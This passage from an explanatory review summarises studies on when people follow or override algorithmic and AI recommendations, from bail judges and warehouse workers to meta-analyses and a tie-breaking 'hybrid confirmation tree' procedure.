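Albright found evidence for this in Kentucky in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Judges there already saw risk scores, and from June 2011 they also received a recommendation for lenient bail when the score fell below a cut-off. The recommendation added no information about the defendant's risk, yet in borderline cases it increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Better predictions alone can't explain that increase. The recommendation may have reduced the blame judges expected for a bad outcome, but judges may also have learned from it how much risk the state considered acceptable.

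Elections provide a second test, since they change how closely the public is watching but not how dangerous defendants are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their earlier behaviour. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more closely did not noticeably improve their decisions. Fear of blame does not always lead judges to detain, though. In the 62-judge study, judges released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained.

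Following a recommendation can mean more work for the person who receives it. At the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm tells warehouse workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Some workers had found a better solution than the algorithm, but others couldn't fit everything into the box it had chosen, or didn't want to try.

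Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box than the algorithm recommended, and made the instructions for those packages easier in advance. In a randomised experiment, this cut switching on the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and packing time by 4.5%. Switching fell even though nobody had tried to make the workers trust the algorithm more, so distrust was probably not the main reason for it.

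In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and Van Woensel (2010) studied 19,417 combinations of product and store in a supermarket chain with automatic ordering. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. Characteristics such as case size and available shelf space helped to predict which orders they moved, which is consistent with managers trying to spread out the work of filling shelves. The researchers concluded that the managers added value by considering factors the system ignored. An evaluation based only on the system's own measure of cost would have missed that value.

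Pay could have a similar effect if it rewards something other than what the algorithm was designed to achieve. The hiring managers, for example, generally did not supervise the people they chose, so they had little to lose personally when someone left after a month. A firm would have to change how it paid some managers and not others to show that this caused their exceptions, and Hoffman and colleagues had no systematic data on pay.

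Some overrides that look like distrust happen because sales records leave out unmet demand. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes staff who order less than an automatic system proposes after a product has sold out, which harms the store's performance. Suppose a shop stocks 10 loaves and sells them all by noon, although 18 customers wanted one that day. The sales record shows 10. A manager who takes this for the day's demand will think the system's proposal of 18 is too high, order fewer and run out again. Showing the manager when the loaves sold out might prevent this more effectively than assuring them that the system is accurate.

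## Pooled data from many experiments

Records from courts and companies rarely show what would have happened if a person had followed the algorithm. Experiments can show this because researchers know the right answers and can score the person, the AI and the two together on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that reported all three scores. They screened 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74, covering 106 experiments and 370 results. These results show how working with an AI affected people's performance, whereas the meta-analysis of preferences for AI or human advice did not cover accuracy.

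### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

Vaccaro and colleagues measured each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

| Person and AI together, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever of the two did better in that experiment | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

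It may seem odd that the pair can do better on average than either partner but worse than the better one. Two invented experiments show how this happens:

| | Person | AI | Together | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 60% | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Experiment 2 | 80% | 60% | 78% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

Experiment 1 has the same scores as the earlier example, in which a user with 100 cases gained 12 points from the model's advice but still under-used it.

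Results also varied widely around the average. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, people working with an algorithm outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone in 140 of 315 results. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which may mean that disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this problem for the −0.23 average.

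### When the AI is the better partner

The results look very different depending on who was better at the task:

| Better partner | Results | Together, compared with the person alone | Together, compared with the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

(In the bottom row, both columns compare the pair with the person. The figures differ only because they come from separate statistical models.)

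The top row is the closest these data come to an overall measure of under-use. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so people could usually have matched the AI's score by copying it. Adding 0.74 and 0.54 gives a gap of roughly 1.28 between people alone and the AI alone. With the AI's input, people closed a little under 60% of that gap.

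Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A calculation supports this explanation. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong, and chooses at random which disagreements to follow the AI in, will score between their own accuracy and the AI's. On the hotel reviews, following it in a random 78% of disagreements would give 69%, so that score is no evidence that people could judge the advice. On the birds, no random policy could give more than 81%, so people who reached 90% must have had some idea of when the AI was right.

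But reluctance to change an answer would also produce part of the pattern. Suppose people accept 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, as in the earlier example. If they are right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, they finish about 8 points below the AI. If the accuracies are reversed, they finish less than 2 points below their unaided score, so the same reluctance does much more harm when the AI is better. However, reluctance can't explain why people who were better than the AI gained from its advice, because that takes some ability to pick out the good recommendations.

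### Tasks, explanations and confidence scores

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared results by type of task and by what the AI showed people:

| | Results | Together, compared with the better partner |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 |

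In a decision task, people choose between options or give a number, while a creation task asks for something open-ended, such as a text. The difference in gain between the two types was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the gain on creation tasks by itself was not. Vaccaro and colleagues think people may supply the ideas in creative work and leave the routine parts to the AI. Alternatively, the AI may have been weaker at creation tasks. People and AI together beat the AI alone by 1.07 standard deviations on these tasks, compared with 0.22 on decision tasks, so people may often have been the better partner.

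Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have hidden an effect. Haag made comparisons within experiments, which avoids that problem for explanations, and also found very little benefit. Confidence scores look slightly more promising than explanations, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could easily be due to chance.

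### Studies since June 2023

The pair's result relative to the better partner rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of overseeing AI, points out that the 2022 and 2023 studies showed no overall gain or loss. A reader in 2023 might have expected the losses to disappear as AI systems and experiments improved.

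They have not disappeared in experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a system of AI agents that finds new papers, reads them and updates the meta-analysis on a schedule. By 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers:

| | Studies from 2020 to June 2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
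|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results available for the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Excluding eight unusual experiments out of 54 reduces the larger loss to −0.20, so that loss doesn't show that people are getting worse at using AI. The figure of 171 is more striking because more than nine-tenths of the new results lack a score for the AI alone. Those results can show that AI helped people, but not whether people would have done better by following it more.

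In the newer studies, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The paper reports no similar improvement over whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. If the AI was usually the better of the two, explanations that merely persuaded people to accept more advice would produce this pattern. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

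Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both measures, but the 2024 meta-analysis had only three experiments of this kind. In one, Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to predict how people would classify them. The model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and a person classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. This arrangement avoids under-reliance because nobody has to accept or reject a recommendation. In another of the three experiments, however, people who edited AI-written summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own.

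The agents that compile these figures can make mistakes too. A checking agent that used a different company's model agreed with 90% of a sample of decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83% of decisions on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The researchers checked only small samples themselves.

Medicine still has too few studies for a useful average. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes ten studies from a search up to June 2025, but only two measured accuracy in a comparable way. Together, those two suggest that doctors with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as doctors without one, but the 95% interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, a range that includes both a large loss of accuracy and an implausibly large gain.

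### Whether people had a chance to learn

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that the 2024 results look so discouraging because few participants had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Researchers went back to all 74 papers and recorded whether participants received feedback during the main task. Two people coded each result independently, and a third judgement settled disagreements. The researchers kept the original coding for explanations.

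Participants received feedback in 98 of the 370 results, nearly always after every case. More typically, they judged about 30 cases in one session without practice or feedback. The reanalysis estimated how the pair did against the better partner (with 95% intervals):

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

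Among results with explanations, the evidence favoured a difference between feedback and no feedback by 21 to 1. The ratio was only 2.4 to 1 across all results, and results without explanations showed no evidence of a difference. The researchers conclude that explanations help when people can check them against outcomes and learn which ones to believe.

This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and only four of those included explanations. In total, 24 results involved both feedback and explanations. None of the ten studies gave feedback to only some participants, so comparing results with and without feedback means comparing different experiments with different tasks.

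The study by Bansal and colleagues, one of the four, illustrates the problem. People and the model were about equally accurate, which makes it easier for the two together to outperform either alone. On the beer reviews, they did so with or without explanations. Results like these can make feedback with explanations look effective in a pooled analysis even when the explanations contributed nothing.

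Only three of the ten studies examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. A better test would randomly assign feedback and explanations on the same task and track whether people became more selective about which advice they followed. Feedback alone could also make them reject more good advice, as it did for Dietvorst's participants.

### Two-thirds of the right advice rejected

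An average score can't show which mistakes people made. To find these mistakes, Berger and colleagues analyzed ten datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people about 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in videos of the bowel, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Some of the data came from experiments already described, including those on hotel reviews and on beer and book reviews, and the 2024 study of dermatologists.

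The AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with people's own judgements in about a third of cases, and in those it was right more often than they were. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

People rejected 80% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected 66% of the right advice. By the signal detection formula given earlier, these rates mean that people had only a weak ability to tell right advice from wrong and were also reluctant to accept advice in general.

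The right remedy depends on whether the larger problem is a general tendency to reject advice or difficulty telling good advice from bad, and this differed between datasets. On the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so people could have improved greatly just by accepting more advice. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people had almost no general tendency to reject advice. Accepting more of it would not have helped them much, and they could have improved substantially only by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

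Explanations did not consistently improve discrimination or reduce reluctance in the four datasets that included them. Less skilled people did not consistently accept more advice than skilled people, although they had more to gain from it.

The 34% and 80% are less certain than they look. In six datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could count how often they switched. In the other four, nobody judged the same case both ways, so the researchers inferred the rates from a control group that saw no advice. Suppose 40% of the control group give a different answer from the AI's about a review, and 30% of the people who see its advice do. The advice seems to have changed 10 of every 40 opposing answers, so the inferred acceptance rate is 25%.

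When everyone in the control group agreed with the AI, there was nobody to persuade, but the researchers recorded an acceptance rate of zero instead of leaving the case out. This makes people look more reluctant to accept advice than they were. It probably also makes them look worse at telling right advice from wrong, since unanimous agreement with the AI is more likely when it is right. Acceptance of right advice also varies by setting, and reached 64% among the dermatology doctors who consulted a language model.

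### Letting a second person break ties

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure, called a hybrid confirmation tree, that doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without advice, and the majority answer is used.

To see why it might work, take 1,000 cases with the average rates from the ten datasets. The person and the AI disagree in about 340, of which the AI is right in 210 and the person in 130:

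| How the disagreement ends | Right when the AI is right (210 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (130 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person ignores the AI | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| The first person sees its advice and decides | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| The AI always wins | 210 | 0 | 210 |

The second person sides with the AI in 71% of the cases where it is right, about twice as often as the first person accepts its advice. But the second person rejects its wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for someone receiving advice. People and AI systems tend to find the same cases difficult, so the second person often makes the same mistake as the AI. The procedure still improves accuracy overall because the AI is right in most disagreements.

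Across the ten datasets, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It did better in every dataset, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, although in three of those, people saw only the explanation and not the AI's answer. It did worse in three comparisons, all with the hotel reviews, where a second person did little better than chance.

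On the table's averages, the tie-breaking procedure scores about the same as the AI alone. It scores higher than advice largely because it recovers the accuracy that people lose by rejecting good recommendations.

### When the second person is worth the cost

If a person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q and all errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

p × q + p² × (1 − q) + p × q × (1 − p)

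The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. In the others, only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, and the same 34% and 20% acceptance rates for people receiving advice, the formulas give:

| Accuracy of each person | With AI advice | With a tie-breaker | AI alone | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
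| 60% | 70% | 77% | 85% | 43% |
| 70% | 77% | 85% | 85% | 36% |
| 80% | 83% | 91% | 85% | 29% |

The procedure is most useful when people are nearly as accurate as the AI and make different mistakes. If the AI is much more accurate, using it alone gives better results and requires no people. Tie-breaking may still make sense in that case if the law requires human approval, because at least one person always supports the final answer. Training people to accept more advice would also make sense, if it could be done.

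*The hybrid confirmation tree*, an earlier paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), shows that shared errors shrink the range of cases in which the procedure can beat the AI. Across six datasets, the procedure was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. An organisation that already pays for several opinions on each case could therefore save money by replacing one of them with an AI.

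For an organisation that now uses one person with AI advice, the procedure costs more. According to the main text of the 2026 comparison with advice, a second person is needed in 22% to 49% of cases, although its supplement gives 20% for experienced bowel specialists. Dividing this extra work by the gain in accuracy gives a rough price for each additional correct decision:

| Dataset | Cases needing a second person | Gain over advice (points) | Extra judgements per additional correct decision |
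|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rearrest | 38% | 5.8 | 7 |
| Bowel growths, experienced specialists | 20% | 2.2 | 9 |
| Skin cancer (Chanda and colleagues) | 33% | 3.3 | 10 |
| Bowel growths, less experienced doctors | 25% | 1.1 | 22 |
| Beer reviews | 30% | 0.3 | About 110 |

Ten extra readings could be reasonable for one more correct cancer diagnosis, but 110 would be far too many for one more correctly judged beer review. The gains for individual datasets are uncertain, especially the small ones, so these numbers are only a guide.

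The procedure's value also depends on which mistakes do the most harm. It was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, it would produce roughly 80 more correct decisions and 27 more errors per 1,000 cases. It would stop being worthwhile if each extra error did about three times as much harm as each error it prevented. The procedure found more of the true positives, such as cancers or deepfakes, in all ten datasets, but correctly cleared more of the negatives in only five. It therefore suits screening for a dangerous disease better than a task in which false alarms do most of the harm.

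The choice of tie-breaker also matters a lot. Among the least accurate third of people, the procedure beat advice by 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third, but did slightly worse than advice when the tie-breaker was another weak performer. A hospital could let junior doctors make the first judgement and call on a senior doctor only to settle disagreements.

Berger and colleagues calculated the results by pairing the answers of people who had judged the cases alone, so nobody in these datasets served as a tie-breaker. A senior doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI have already disagreed might look more carefully, or might try to guess which answer came from the AI. A live trial would show whether the 4.45-point difference holds up, and whether doctors under time pressure still judge the first case independently when they know someone else will settle the difficult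 ones.
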